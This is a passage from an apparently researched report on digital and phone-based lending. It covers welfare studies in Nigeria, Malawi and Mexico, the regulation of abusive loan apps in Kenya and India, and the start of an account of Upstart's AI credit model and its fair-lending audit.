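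Tala (2025), a competitor of Branch, announced that the study showed a "significant positive impact on the financial well-being of our customers". But Chen and colleagues had said that they could not measure the effect on borrowers approved in the normal way, who make up most of a lender's customers.

The Nigerian trial has two more limits, which would apply even if every lender were like Branch. One is the short follow-up. Customers who repay can borrow progressively more, so the largest debts come after the period the researchers observed. *Opening the Black Box on the Impact of Inclusive Credit* (Nielsen, Spaven and colleagues, 2026), a review for CGAP of 405 studies of credit, concludes that harm from repeated borrowing for everyday spending accumulates gradually, and that studies of a single point in time miss it. The benefits of borrowing to invest can also take years to appear, according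 to the review, so a longer trial might have found more harm or more benefit.

The other limit is that an average gain can hide serious harm to some borrowers. If one borrower in ten lost one standard deviation of well-being and the other nine each gained 0.42, the average would still be a gain of 0.28. Only about 100 of the people interviewed had both a low score and automatic approval, so about ten of them would have been harmed, too few to identify. Borrowers who were harmed might also be the least willing to answer the phone. Park and colleagues say that the studies they reviewed, including this one, were too small to detect such differences between borrowers.

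By 2022 the research team was using the trial's data to develop a credit score that would predict whether a loan will leave the applicant better off, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users*. Lenders could use it alongside an ordinary score, which predicts whether the applicant will repay. Because the sample included so few low-scoring borrowers, the team will probably need a much larger trial to make the new score's predictions reliable.

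## Late fees and a borrower-education trial in Malawi

Branch charged its Nigerian customers nothing extra for paying late. Kutchova, a phone loan in Malawi, charged a very late payer more than twice as much in late fees as in ordinary charges, and new borrowers could not find out the true late fee in advance. In *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2024) studied how the loan affected people and whether a short lesson about its terms helped them repay on time. The figures below come from their May 2023 manuscript, which has the same abstract as the 2024 paper.

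The phone company Airtel offered the Kutchova loan through its mobile-money service, and FDH Bank supplied the money. When they relaunched the loan in December 2017, FDH's managing director called it a step "towards financial inclusion" and said every Malawian stood to benefit, according to Nyasa Times' *Airtel Malawi, FDH Bank relaunch Kutchova loan* (2017). The underserved here were people in remote areas and people with no bank account or collateral. Malawi has many such people. AFI's *Malawi GIF Case Study* (2026), from a network of financial regulators, reports that 69% of women use formal financial services, compared with 82% of men, and that rural areas are far behind the cities.

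Before another relaunch of the loans in July 2019, a credit-scoring firm rated 590,000 customers on their use of mobile money. About 44,000 reached the qualifying score of 834, but the bank ran short of funds and fewer than 27,000 got access. Two-thirds of those who did could borrow only 1,000 kwacha ($1.40), roughly the price of a kilogram of maize flour. Customers near the cut-off averaged more than 11 years of schooling, compared with 4.7 nationally, and about 70% had electricity.

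### What the loan cost

Kutchova charged a 10% fee on 15-day loans, which is about 243% a year (10% × 365/15). This calculation does not compound the fee, and it follows the effective interest rate formula in the Reserve Bank of Malawi's *Financial Services (Disclosure Requirements for Credit Products) Directive 2018* (2018). Withdrawing a K1,000 loan as cash cost another 8%, which raises the rate to 438%. About 30% of borrowers spent the money on airtime and avoided that charge.

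Airtel's published terms listed a late fee of 2.5% for every 15 days, but the loan records showed that borrowers paid 12.5% as soon as they missed the deadline and another 10% after 15 more days. The 12.5% consisted of the published penalty plus the original 10% fee, charged a second time. The table shows the difference for a K1,000 loan, leaving out the cash withdrawal charge.

| When the borrower repays | Fees under the published terms | Fees charged | Annual rate charged |
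|---|---|---|---|
| By the deadline on day 15 | K100 | K100 | 243% |
| An hour after the deadline | about K125 | K225 | 548% |
| Just before the end of day 30 | about K125 | K225 | 274% |
| Just after day 30 | about K150 | K325 | 395% |

These rates are very high, but the first late fee on K1,000 was only about 18 US cents. The rates matter more for people who borrow repeatedly, and the average borrower took nearly five loans in ten months.

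The phone menu for requesting a loan did not mention late fees. Borrowers learned of the 12.5% charge from a text message about 22 hours before the deadline, usually two weeks after receiving the money.

### What borrowers knew and paid

In a survey of people who had used Kutchova, 29% knew the basic fee, 47% knew when the loan was due, and 46% knew there was a late fee.

Borrowers repaid 38% of loans in full and on time, repaid 47% in full but late, and never fully repaid the other 15%. On loans repaid in full but late, borrowers paid an average of about 27% in fees instead of the ordinary 10%. Over ten months the average borrower took loans worth $18.26 and paid $1.73 in late fees, nearly as much as the ordinary 10% charge. Almost half of borrowers paid late at least twice.

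Some of these fees were avoidable. At the deadline, Airtel added the late fee and then deducted what the customer owed from her mobile-money account. About a fifth of the loans that missed the deadline were paid off within a day, which means those borrowers already had the money in their accounts but had not sent it themselves.

The lender recovered 105% of what it lent, but without late fees it would have recovered only about 97%, assuming the same people repaid. Brailovskaya and colleagues point out that a lender that depends on late fees has a reason to look for customers who have money but overlook deadlines. In their data, the people who paid the most in late fees were younger and better educated than other customers, so the cost did not fall mainly on the poorest.

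Advertising also brought in worse loans. Airtel promoted Kutchova on 23 July 2019, and customers took more than 2,000 loans that day, twice the usual weekly number. They repaid about ten percentage points less of their principal than customers who borrowed on other days, and the lender lost money on the extra loans.

### Effects on people near the cut-off

The researchers used the qualifying score for a regression discontinuity, as the M-Shwari study did. They surveyed 3,996 customers who scored between 827 and 842, about 70% of those they tried to reach. Most interviews took place in March and early April 2020. Of the customers who scored just high enough to qualify, 34% borrowed in the nine months after the launch, taking about $5.70 each in total. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the standard errors.

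| Outcome | Below the cut-off | Effect of qualifying | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with own financial well-being | 55% | +12 points | 4 to 20 |
| Index of financial security | 0.38 | −0.02 | −0.10 to 0.06 |
| Took a loan from another source | 59% | +7 points | −3 to 17 |
| Amount borrowed from other sources | $29.87 | +$1.28 | −$10.30 to +$12.90 |

The published abstract fairly reports "no evidence" that access to the loans harmed people's perceived well-being. The interval for satisfaction excludes any fall, and the interval for the security index, which combines questions on food, bills and readiness for emergencies, includes only small changes.

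The gain in satisfaction is harder to believe. If it came entirely from people who borrowed, loans totalling less than $6 would have had to satisfy about a third of them who would otherwise have been dissatisfied. The simple averages differ by only five points, 55% below the cut-off and 60% above it. Satisfaction is also the only one of several measures that clearly improved, and the index, which covers more specific problems, did not change. Perhaps some people were pleased just to know that they could borrow.

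Almost nobody used Kutchova to cope with a shock. Among households that needed money after a shock, the median need was $26, far more than most customers could borrow. This may explain why the loan did not reproduce M-Shwari's effect on going without food or medicine. The researchers did not measure income or spending because they expected such small loans to have little effect on either. The findings also apply only to people at the cut-off with the smallest limit, and an average can hide losses among those who repeatedly paid late.

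### A lesson by phone

Since so few borrowers knew the loan terms, the researchers tested whether teaching borrowers the terms would help. In August 2019 they randomly divided 26,467 newly eligible customers into four groups of about 6,600. One group received an automated call with a 15-minute interactive story about a shopkeeper who needs K10,000 for new stock. Listeners pressed keys to answer questions about the fee, the due date and the penalty for paying late. The story also covered withdrawal charges, credit bureaus and cheaper ways to get the money. Customers who finished received K500 of airtime, and everyone in the group got three text messages repeating the terms.

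A second group got only the text messages. A third got a three-minute call that told them Kutchova existed, and the fourth got nothing. About half of the lesson group took part in the lesson. The effects below are averages over the whole group, so they are probably about half as large as the effects on those who took part.

| Outcome | Group that got nothing | Effect of the lesson | 95% interval |
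|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the terms | – | +0.32 SD | 0.20 to 0.44 |
| Took a loan within nine months | 40.6% | +1.9 points | 0.3 to 3.5 |
| Amount borrowed in nine months | $6.58 | +$0.58 | $0.06 to $1.09 |
| Loan repaid in full and on time | 41.3% | +1.6 points | −0.8 to 4.0 |
| In default after nine months | 19.7% | +1.6 points | 0.4 to 2.8 |

Knowledge clearly improved. The share who knew the basic fee rose by 18 percentage points from 30%, and the share who knew that a late fee existed rose by 15 points from 28%. The text messages alone had almost no effect on knowledge.

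The lesson did not detectably improve on-time repayment, although the data do not rule out a gain of up to four points. The researchers also randomized the day of the call, and customers who heard the lesson just before a loan fell due were no more likely to pay on time than those who heard it just after.

The working paper, *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (2021), reported that the lesson "marginally improved loan repayment", but the published abstract states that it "did not increase timely loan repayment". J-PAL's page *Digital Credit Literacy Campaign in Malawi* gives both accounts. The earlier wording has some basis, since the share of loans on which borrowers repaid nothing fell by about one percentage point from 11%. But the lesson was meant to change timely repayment, which is the outcome the later wording describes.

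Default per person rose even though individual loans did slightly better, because people who had the lesson took more loans and so had more chances to default. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table. In July, before any calls went out, the lesson group was already borrowing more, by 1.9 points on a base of 22.6%. The researchers adjusted for this difference but may not have removed all of it. The increases in borrowing and default are also no longer significant at the usual 5% level after a correction for testing many outcomes.

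The penalties for defaulting were also modest. The main one was losing access to Kutchova. Airtel warned borrowers that it would report them to a credit bureau, but as of January 2023 it had apparently never done so.

The lesson about costs made people borrow more, perhaps because many had expected the loan to cost more than it did. Of those who completed the lesson, 65% said the loan was cheaper than they had thought, and 10% said it was more expensive. By contrast, a trial in the United States that inspired this one found that clearer information led payday-loan customers to borrow less. The researchers suggest that cheap credit is so scarce in Malawi that 10% for two weeks does not look bad.

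The lesson also contained a serious mistake. Mary's story gave the late fee as 2.5%, which the researchers had taken from Airtel's published terms. They discovered the real charge only when they analysed the loan records, and later sent a correction by text. They doubt that the error explains the extra borrowing, because most people had not known of any late fee and so were unlikely to be reassured by a figure of 2.5%. That is a reasonable argument about demand, but a lesson with the true figure might still have deterred some people from borrowing or led them to pay on time.

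### Disclosure in place of firmer rules

Regulators often prefer disclosure and education to limits on prices or lenders' conduct, expecting informed borrowers to refuse bad loans and avoid penalties while everyone else keeps access to credit. In Malawi, the phone lesson informed people but did not reduce default. This is good evidence against relying on such a lesson to protect borrowers, but much weaker evidence against accurate disclosure, which new borrowers never received before taking the loan.

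A 2018 directive from the Reserve Bank of Malawi requires lenders to state the effective interest rate and any late-payment penalty before a customer signs, and allows fines of up to K50 million. It covers any financial institution authorised to lend, which seems to include FDH Bank. Yet a customer who requested a Kutchova loan in October 2021 saw no terms during the application, and the website still gave the late fee as 2.5%. For a disclosure rule to work, someone has to compare the published price with the actual charges, and in this case economists found the discrepancy by accident.

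The trial did not test any firmer rule, such as a cap on late fees or a licence that a lender could lose for misstating its charges. A cap would have saved late payers money. But the lender was barely recovering its loans even with those fees, so it might have raised the basic charge or stopped lending to riskier customers, as Kenyan lenders did under the interest cap. A narrower rule might cost less. If Airtel had been required to take the money from a customer's account before adding the late fee, about a fifth of the loans that missed the deadline would have avoided it. No study has tested this, and the lender could also respond by charging everyone more.

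### Slower loans in Mexico

One study, *Too Fast, Too Furious?* (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2023), tests a change to the loan itself. It examines an online lender in Mexico that offered loans of about $75 to $150 for up to 30 days, at annual rates of up to 479%. About 27% of the loans ended in default. The *Journal of Development Economics* published the study in 2025.

The lender approved applications all day but sent the money to borrowers in batches, two to four times a day at no fixed hour. Someone who applied slightly too late for one batch had to wait for the next, without knowing that batches existed. The researchers compared borrowers on either side of these cut-offs in a sample of 11,512 loans. They inferred the cut-offs from the lender's records and dropped loans from the 20 minutes after each one, because slow applications in that period would have distorted the comparison.

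Missing a batch lengthened the wait from about ten hours to about twenty. It raised the share of loans repaid by 5.6 percentage points (95% interval roughly 1 to 10), cutting defaults by 21%. Borrowers who waited longer were no more likely to cancel, so the delay did not raise repayment by driving away people who would have defaulted. The effect appeared mainly among married borrowers whose money arrived the next day instead of the same day. The researchers suggest that a night's delay gives couples time to discuss how to spend the money, but they had no data on spending, and patterns in small subgroups can arise by chance.

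This effect on repayment is larger than any effect of the Malawian lesson, though the two studies measured different outcomes for very different loans. Better repayment clearly helps the lender and probably helps borrowers too, since this lender reported defaulters to a credit bureau. But the records do not show whether anyone went without medicine or borrowed elsewhere during the extra hours. Speed may matter much more to the Kenyan households that borrowed in an emergency than to someone buying airtime. The Mexican borrowers also did not expect to wait. If a regulator imposed a publicly known waiting period, some people would probably plan around it, and others might turn to an unlicensed lender who paid at once.

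## Loan apps that harass borrowers in Kenya and India

The lenders in the Kenyan, Nigerian and Malawian studies let economists analyse their records. These lenders punished defaulters mainly by refusing them further loans or threatening to damage their credit records. Other loan apps call a defaulter's mother, boss and neighbours. None of the three studies covers such an app, although complaints about them led Kenya and India to regulate phone lending more tightly.

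### How a predatory loan app works

A predatory loan app lends small sums to almost anyone, hides most of the price and collects by intimidation. When a customer installs it, the app asks for permission to read her contact list, and often her call log, location and photos. Mainstream lenders such as Tala and Branch have used contact lists, call logs and location to score applicants, as Gubbins and Totolo explain in *Digital Credit in Kenya* (2025). So the data that help a lender judge someone without a credit history also give it a list of people to call if she doesn't repay.

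The loan is due within days or weeks, and the app withholds part of it as a fee. If the borrower can't repay, the same company or a related one may offer her a new loan to clear the old one. Collectors then turn to her contacts. The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Working Group on Digital Lending* (2021) describes these methods. Some lenders have no collectors in the field and instead misuse their access to borrowers' phones, and some threaten borrowers with real or invented police complaints. According to Inc42's *RBI Spots 600 Illegal Lending Apps Out Of 1,100*, some apps also fail to record settlements, so a borrower who has paid can still appear to owe money.

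In a hypothetical example, an app called SwiftRupee advertises interest of 0.1% a day, or 36.5% a year. Meera borrows ₹5,000 for seven days. The app deducts a 30% "processing fee", so she receives ₹3,500, and a week later she owes ₹5,035. She pays ₹1,535 to use ₹3,500 for a week, an annual percentage rate of about 2,290%.

Suppose Meera can't pay on day 7. SwiftRupee offers her a larger loan on the same terms, just big enough to clear the first, and repeats the offer each week.

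| Week | Loan Meera signs for | Amount left after the 30% fee | Where that money goes | Owed a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ₹5,000 | ₹3,500 | To Meera | ₹5,035 |
| 2 | ₹7,193 | ₹5,035 | Repays loan 1 | ₹7,243 |
| 3 | ₹10,347 | ₹7,243 | Repays loan 2 | ₹10,420 |
| 4 | ₹14,886 | ₹10,420 | Repays loan 3 | ₹14,990 |

After four weeks she owes almost ₹15,000, although SwiftRupee has given her only ₹3,500, all of it on the first day.

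At these prices the lender hardly needs to know whom it is lending to. Before running costs, it gets its money back if 70% of borrowers make the first payment, while a lender that charges 7.5%, as M-Shwari did, needs 93%. The contact list then works much like collateral, because it gives the lender something to threaten when the borrower owns nothing worth seizing.

### Kenya before licensing

Kenya's central bank supervised M-Shwari because a bank ran it, but had no power over lenders that did not take deposits. Tala entered the market in 2014 and Branch in 2015, and by 2018 Tala alone had reportedly lent to more than a million people. *Report on the Competition Authority of Kenya Digital Credit Market Inquiry* (Putman, Mazer and Blackmon, 2021) gives estimates of up to several hundred digital lenders at one time. App lenders needed no licence, published no default figures and were not subject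 to the 2016 interest cap.

Gubbins and Totolo analysed an early 2017 phone survey of 3,129 adults, weighted to represent Kenyans who owned a mobile phone. About half of the digital borrowers had paid late or defaulted at some point, and 12.5% said they had defaulted. To repay, about a third had borrowed more, cut back on food, skipped a school-fee payment, sold belongings or gone without medical treatment. Cutting back on food was the most common, reported by one borrower in five.

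Half of the most vulnerable borrowers had made such a sacrifice, compared with one in seven of the least vulnerable. Part of that gap exists because the vulnerability score counts families that had gone without food or medicine in the past year. Only 8% of borrowers in the survey had used their latest loan for an emergency, which casts some doubt on the idea that these loans are mainly for emergencies.

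The Kenyan default figure is probably too low. CGAP's *Kenya's Digital Credit Revolution Five Years On* warns of under-reporting, and in the Nigerian trial fewer than half as many people admitted to defaulting as the lender's records showed. In a parallel survey in Tanzania, which CGAP's *A Digital Credit Revolution* compares with the Kenyan one, 31% of digital borrowers had defaulted but only 9% had cut back on food to repay. Kenyans may have felt more pressure to pay and cut back on food instead of defaulting, but differences in loan size or income could also explain the results.

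Putman and colleagues did a second survey for Kenya's competition authority in late 2020, in which 77% of mobile-loan users said they had been unable to repay a loan at least once. The apparent sharp deterioration is hard to interpret because the survey followed the pandemic's first months, drew on a different population and asked about a borrower's whole history, which by then was three years longer.

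The inquiry also used lenders' transaction records to calculate what loans cost given how long borrowers kept the money. The median annual rate was 96.5% and the mean was 280.5%. The mean is so much higher partly because many people repaid early and still paid the full fee. At one lender, even customers who had never paid a penalty were paying above-average prices after their seventh loan. Competition did little to correct this. Only 12% of borrowers mentioned price as a reason for choosing a lender, and only 27% knew what any other lender charged.

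Loan apps made few of the loans behind these figures, though the figures are often used against them. Banks and phone companies supplied 97% of digital loans in 2018, and the largest product in the inquiry's records was an overdraft with about 22 million advances a month. In the 2017 survey, 14% of people whose latest loan came from M-Shwari had defaulted on a digital loan, compared with 8% of those who had last used another lender. App customers needed a smartphone and so were probably better off, which may explain some of the difference. Still, late payment and skipped meals occurred across the whole market, including its supervised part. Harassment through a borrower's contacts is a separate problem, and neither survey gives a good measure of how common it was.

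### Blacklisting

Banks could also pressure borrowers by reporting them to a credit bureau. Mustafa, Wachira and colleagues (2017), in *Where Credit Is Due*, counted 2.7 million Kenyans with a negative listing over three years, 400,000 of them for debts under $2. Borrowers who had repaid could need a clearance certificate to prove it. The certificate cost KSh 2,200 ($22), while M-Shwari's smallest loan limit at the time was KSh 100.

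In April 2020 Kenya's central bank removed all negative listings below KSh 1,000 from the credit-information system and barred unregulated lenders, including Tala and Branch, from the system. Munda (2020) reported in Business Daily that this followed a public outcry over the system's misuse.

The ban protected people from losing access to bank credit over a tiny app loan, but it also stopped app lenders from seeing what an applicant already owed. Even before the pandemic, a third of mobile-loan users had held several loans at once. At one of the two app lenders in the inquiry's records, 65% of the borrowers had also borrowed from at least one of three other lenders. Because lenders could no longer threaten borrowers with a bad credit record, they may also have had more reason to call relatives to collect debts, though no evidence on this has emerged.

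### Kenya's licences and fines

Kenya's Parliament gave the central bank power over digital lenders in December 2021, and license applications opened in March 2022. The bank cited high prices, unethical debt collection and abuse of personal information as reasons for regulating them. It reviews each applicant's business model and consumer protection, and whether its owners and managers are fit to run a lender. By 14 July 2026 it had received more than 800 applications and licensed 252 lenders, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026). Most of the remaining applicants still had documents to submit.

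Anyone can look up a lender in the Central Bank of Kenya's *Directory of Digital Credit Providers* (2026). A typical entry gives the company's name, address, telephone number and licence date. A borrower who knows only the app's name may first have to find out which company runs it.

Kenya's data protection commissioner can fine a lender for misusing contacts, whether or not it has a licence. In 2023 the commissioner fined Mulla Pride, the company behind the apps KeCredit and Faircash, KSh 2.975 million (about $20,000) for using contact details obtained from third parties to send threatening messages and make threatening calls. The commissioner also fined another lender, Whitepath, KSh 5 million that year. The law caps such fines at KSh 5 million or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Mulla Pride's fine equals about 165 loans of the current average size, a real cost to a small company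 but a minor one to a large lender.

Licensing has not closed Kenya's digital loan market. By May 2026 licensed lenders had made 8.37 million loans worth KSh 150.56 billion, an average of about KSh 18,000 each, up from 7.5 million loans worth KSh 133.5 billion in February, according to HapaKenya's *List of CBK licensed digital loan companies in Kenya April 2026* (2026). These appear to be running totals, which would rise even if lending slowed, and some of the increase may come from newly licensed companies reporting for the first time.

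Complaints have continued too. In 2025 the competition authority was investigating several digital lenders after a surge in complaints about excessive interest and hidden clauses, according to Business Daily's *CAK probes digital lenders over high fees, opaque loan terms*. *Digital Debt and the Law* (Goretti, 2025) adds that some borrowers complained of irregularly short repayment periods and demands for repayment in foreign currency. Neither article separates licensed from unlicensed lenders, so it is unclear whether the main remedy is enforcement against unlicensed lenders or stricter licence conditions. People may also complain more once there is an authority that listens, so a rise in complaints does not by itself mean more abuse.

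### India's illegal apps

The Reserve Bank of India began its inquiry in January 2021, after a wave of complaints during the pandemic. Its working group searched 81 app stores and found about 1,100 loan apps for Indian Android users, and it classed about 600 of them as illegal. The group's lending figures come from banks and registered finance companies, so they don't show how many people borrowed from those 600 apps.

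The portal run by India's central bank received about 2,562 complaints about loan apps between January 2020 and March 2021. Most were about companies the bank did not regulate, but a sizeable share were about apps working with registered lenders, especially small non-banking financial companies (NBFCs), which can lend but are not banks. Under what the working group called the "rent-an-NBFC" model, an app company finds and scores borrowers and pursues them for repayment, while an NBFC is the lender in name. The app company promises to cover the first losses, so it carries a lender's risk without a lender's capital, and it passes the cost to borrowers. One regulated lender had partnered with 36 apps. The ombudsman for finance companies did not cover many of the smaller NBFCs, which were making most of the small digital loans.

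Money9's *RBI working group recommends new law to end illegal digital lending* (2021) noted media reports of people who had killed themselves after unrelenting harassment by loan apps. A BBC investigation in October 2023 counted at least 60 such deaths in India and described collectors who blackmailed borrowers with doctored nude photographs. Such a count can't establish how much harassment contributed to each death, since people in debt often have other troubles, and it misses cases that never reached the police or the press. But it documents a harm that none of the welfare studies of digital credit was designed to measure.

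### What India changed

The working group proposed that only regulated or registered lenders should lend their own money through apps. Loan money would move directly between the lender's and borrower's accounts. Lenders would have to state the full annual cost, allow borrowers a short period to back out, and give a reason for every refusal. An official body would check the apps and keep a public register. The group thought disclosure alone would not be enough, and wrote that consumer protection should outweigh innovation where the two conflict.

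The group did not recommend a price cap. It argued that lenders would raise their rates to any ceiling and stop serving risky borrowers, as seems to have happened to some people under Kenya's interest cap.

The Reserve Bank turned many of these proposals into guidelines in September 2022. They bind banks, NBFCs and the apps that work for them, and they forbid those apps to read contact lists, call logs and media files. A lender that complied would have to show Meera a cost of about 2,290% instead of 36.5%. It could not let an app company deduct its own fee from her loan or use a copied contact list to message her relatives.

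The Digital Lending Directions of May 2025 brought the rules together and required every regulated lender to report its apps to the Reserve Bank, which has published the list since July 2025. People can use the list to check whether an app that claims to work for a bank really does. The Reserve Bank doesn't verify what lenders submit, so a listing doesn't show that an app treats borrowers well. Apps with no regulated partner were already operating outside the law, so new duties for regulated lenders do little to stop them, and only police, payment companies and app stores can.

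App stores had some effect. According to the working group's report, police and government agencies sent Google lists with about 390 entries, some of them duplicates, and Google removed just over 200 apps for breaking its policies and judged 88 compliant. The Indian government later told parliament that Google had removed more than 2,500 loan apps between April 2021 and July 2022 and more than 2,200 between September 2022 and August 2023, so the monthly rate did not fall. Stricter policies probably account for some of the later removals, but new apps were evidently replacing the old ones.

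Complaints fell from 919 in December 2020 to 250 in March 2021. The peak followed a press release on 23 December in which the Reserve Bank warned the public about unauthorised apps and told people where to complain. Complaints then fell as the publicity faded and police investigated. This was more than a year before the 2022 guidelines, so the drop is not evidence that they worked.

### Two bodies of evidence

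In 2024, Innovations for Poverty Action and the Center for Effective Global Action (CEGA), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed research on small loans made by phone. The causal studies, which compare borrowers with similar people who lacked access to the loans, showed no average harm and a modest gain in well-being. But surveys, complaints and lenders' records showed rising debt stress, hidden prices, overcharging and predatory collection.

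| | Causal studies | Descriptive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders covered | A few that share data with researchers | Whole markets, including some illegal apps |
| Question answered | Are borrowers better or worse off than without the loan? | How many borrowers report a problem, and which one? |
| Main finding | No average harm, modest gain in well-being | Debt stress, hidden prices, abusive collection |
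| Main weakness | Can miss rare, late or severe harm | Has no comparison group |

The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, cites the review in *Strengthening Resilience and Financial Health through Digital Credit* (2026) to support its claim that digital credit has the "potential to improve resilience and financial health". According to Innovations for Poverty Action, most of the evidence shows no effect on either. The evidence is better for the other part of the GSMA's claim, that borrowers gain a greater sense of well-being.

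Cassara, who used to work at CEGA, suggests in *The Future of Digital Credit* that some borrowers gain while others lose, and that the gains and losses roughly cancel out. This may be right, but the studies do not demonstrate it, because none was large enough to identify the losers. A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of research mostly describe different lenders, since an app that collects debts by blackmail is unlikely to share its records with economists. Even-Tov, one of the researchers who found large gains among a Kenyan lender's customers, similarly said in Zawya's *Digital credit improves Kenyans' financial health despite shortfalls* that the results came from a single lender and might not generalise, because some lenders were predatory and could trap people in debt.

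Good and bad lenders overlap in some ways. The Malawian lender in the causal studies charged late fees far above its published terms, and M-Shwari's customers often paid late.

Harassment may also be too rare to change an average noticeably. Suppose it lowers the well-being of one borrower in 200 by two standard deviations and affects nobody else. The average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 160,000 people in each group to detect that. But among Tala's first million customers, the same rate would mean 5,000 people in serious distress.

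A short follow-up could also miss much of the harm, because harassment starts only after a missed payment and repeated rollovers take weeks or months to build up. Shaming also hurts people who never borrowed. A defaulter's sister who gets ten abusive calls a day is in neither the treatment group nor the control group, so the estimate omits her distress.

The descriptive evidence is biased in the opposite direction. People often borrow because they are already short of money, so some of the Kenyans who cut back on food to repay a loan would have cut back without one. Going without was common even among households that M-Shwari had at first refused. The surveys can show that many borrowers are in difficulty, but not how much of it the loans caused. This problem is much smaller for harassment, because only borrowers and people in their contact lists receive threats about a loan.

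Kim and Duvendack (2025) observe that academic research has paid little attention to illegal collection and breaches of privacy.

### Predatory inclusion

In *Predatory Inclusion and Education Debt* (2017), the sociologists Seamster and Charron-Chénier used survey data from 2001 to 2013 to study racial differences in household debt in the United States. They found that the gap in most types of debt had returned to its level before the financial crisis, but student debt had grown substantially for Black households relative to white ones. They described this as predatory inclusion, in which institutions give a group they used to exclude access, but on "exploitative terms that limit or eliminate their long-term benefits".

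The idea is useful here because it treats access as only half of a benefit claim. Meera got credit that a bank would have refused her, so an app company could truthfully count her as newly included. But a seven-day loan of ₹3,500 on these terms is unlikely to leave her better off unless it prevents a very costly emergency.

The label does not fit every expensive lender. Applying it requires evidence that the terms wipe out the benefit, and the three causal studies show no sign of that for M-Shwari, Branch or the Malawian loan. It is a much better fit for apps that withhold a third of the loan and blackmail defaulters, although the evidence there is limited to the loan terms and borrowers' accounts, since no trial has measured the outcome.

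### Would refused borrowers go to moneylenders?

Defenders of loan apps reply that people the apps turn away still need money, and may go to a moneylender who charges more and is no gentler. A comparison of the two kinds of loan by Innovations for Poverty Action gives this some support. It describes informal interest rates as generally "high to very high" and phone-loan rates as "moderate to high", though informal lenders are more flexible about repayment. It also describes phone loans as supervised by the central bank, which is not true of illegal apps.

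It is unclear how many borrowers would switch to moneylenders if they lost access to phone loans. The slight fall in borrowing from moneylenders in the Nigerian trial suggests that some refused applicants do turn to them. CGAP's *Helping or Hurting* reports that only a third of digital borrowers in Tanzania had cut their use of other loans. Gubbins and Totolo found no sign that digital credit had reduced informal borrowing in Kenya. If most phone loans come on top of other borrowing, most people who lost access would borrow less, which might hurt some of them and help others.

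Much informal credit also comes from relatives, who often charge nothing. Even a moneylender can be cheaper than a predatory app. At 20% a month, a moneylender would charge Meera ₹700 to borrow ₹3,500 for a month, less than half of what SwiftRupee takes in a week.

The reply is strongest against rules that make small loans unprofitable, such as a low price cap, and Kenya's experience with its interest cap supports it there. It is much weaker against a ban on copying contact lists. Such a ban may reduce access somewhat, because some lenders would probably collect less without the threat of contacting people on those lists, and would refuse more applicants. But Branch lent to low-scoring Nigerians, at high rates, while relying mainly on the threat of refusing further loans.

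## Upstart and the audit of an AI lender in the United States

In the United States, the main dispute about AI lending is over who gets approved, rather than how lenders collect. Upstart is an unusually well-documented case. It opened in 2014 as an online platform for personal loans. Partner banks make the loans and set their own requirements, and Upstart supplies the model that scores applicants. Upstart (2020) told the CFPB that no loan on the platform costs more than 35.99% a year, so even its most expensive loans are far cheaper than M-Shwari's.

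The model estimates how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early, since early repayment costs the lender interest. It uses ordinary credit-file data and alternative data, meaning facts that a credit file does not normally contain, such as the applicant's education and employment history.

### What Upstart claimed

In 2017 Upstart said that its model helped people "who wouldn't otherwise qualify on fair terms", such as younger borrowers and recent immigrants. In 2019 a CFPB post by the officials Patrice Ficklin and Paul Watkins compared Upstart's model with a more traditional one.

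| Applicants | Change in approvals under Upstart's model |
|---|---|
| All | +27% |
| Credit score from 620 to 660 ("near prime") | about twice as many |
| Under 25 | +32% |
| Income under $50,000 | +13% |
| Each race, ethnicity and sex group tested | +23% to +29% |

Average annual rates on approved loans were also 16% lower.

Upstart produced all these figures, and the CFPB did not repeat the analysis. The traditional model was a hypothetical one that used standard application and credit-file data without machine learning, and Upstart ran both models on its own applicants. The 27% is therefore the difference between two models, and it does not show how many of the extra applicants could have borrowed from a bank, a credit union or a credit-card company.

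The post also gives no default rates, so readers cannot check whether the extra approvals came from better predictions or from accepting more risk, although the lower prices make the second explanation less likely. It does not separate the effect of the alternative data from that of machine learning, which matters because the school data later became the most disputed part of the model.

Approvals rose by only 13% for applicants earning under $50,000, about half the average increase of 27%, so they must have risen by more than 27% for better-paid applicants. Young and near-prime applicants gained more than average, but a young applicant with a good salary and a short credit history is underserved in a different way from a low-paid applicant.

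The 16% fall in rates is relative, so an average rate of 25% would drop to 21%. In 2017 Upstart claimed that its non-traditional data let it charge 5.6 percentage points less than it would using traditional data alone. The two figures would match only if the traditional model charged about 35% on average, nearly the platform's maximum. The comparisons may differ in other ways, but Upstart explained what it had compared much more clearly for the 16% figure, which dates from 2019.

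Upstart then announced that "according to the CFPB" its model approved 27% more borrowers than "traditional lending models". This wording presented the company's own simulation, which compared its model with a single hypothetical one, as a regulator's finding about lenders in general.

### The no-action letter

Upstart supplied the figures under a no-action letter, the first the CFPB had issued. In 2017 the agency's staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the 1974 law against discrimination in lending. In return, Upstart had to report on its loan applications, its approval decisions and the model's effect on access to credit for underserved groups. The CFPB limited the letter to the model Upstart had described when applying for it, and said it was not endorsing any variable or technique.

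The CFPB renewed the letter in 2020 and ended it in June 2022 at Upstart's request. Manas (2022), in *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request*, reported that the company wanted to keep its risk models accurate and also cited the bureau's changing priorities. The first reason is understandable because the letter protected a particular model, and a lender that keeps retraining its model may have to ask each time whether the protection still applies.

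The letter bound only the CFPB's staff. Private groups and state officials could still challenge the model, and by 2020 two groups were doing so.

### School data and the 2020 agreement

The dispute over Upstart began in February 2020, according to *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report of Relman Colfax, the law firm that audited the company. It began when the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study of lenders that used education data. The study concluded that graduates of historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants because of where they had studied. Upstart disputed this. Five Democratic senators wrote to Upstart and other companies, warning that regulators had found that using such data could break the law in some circumstances.

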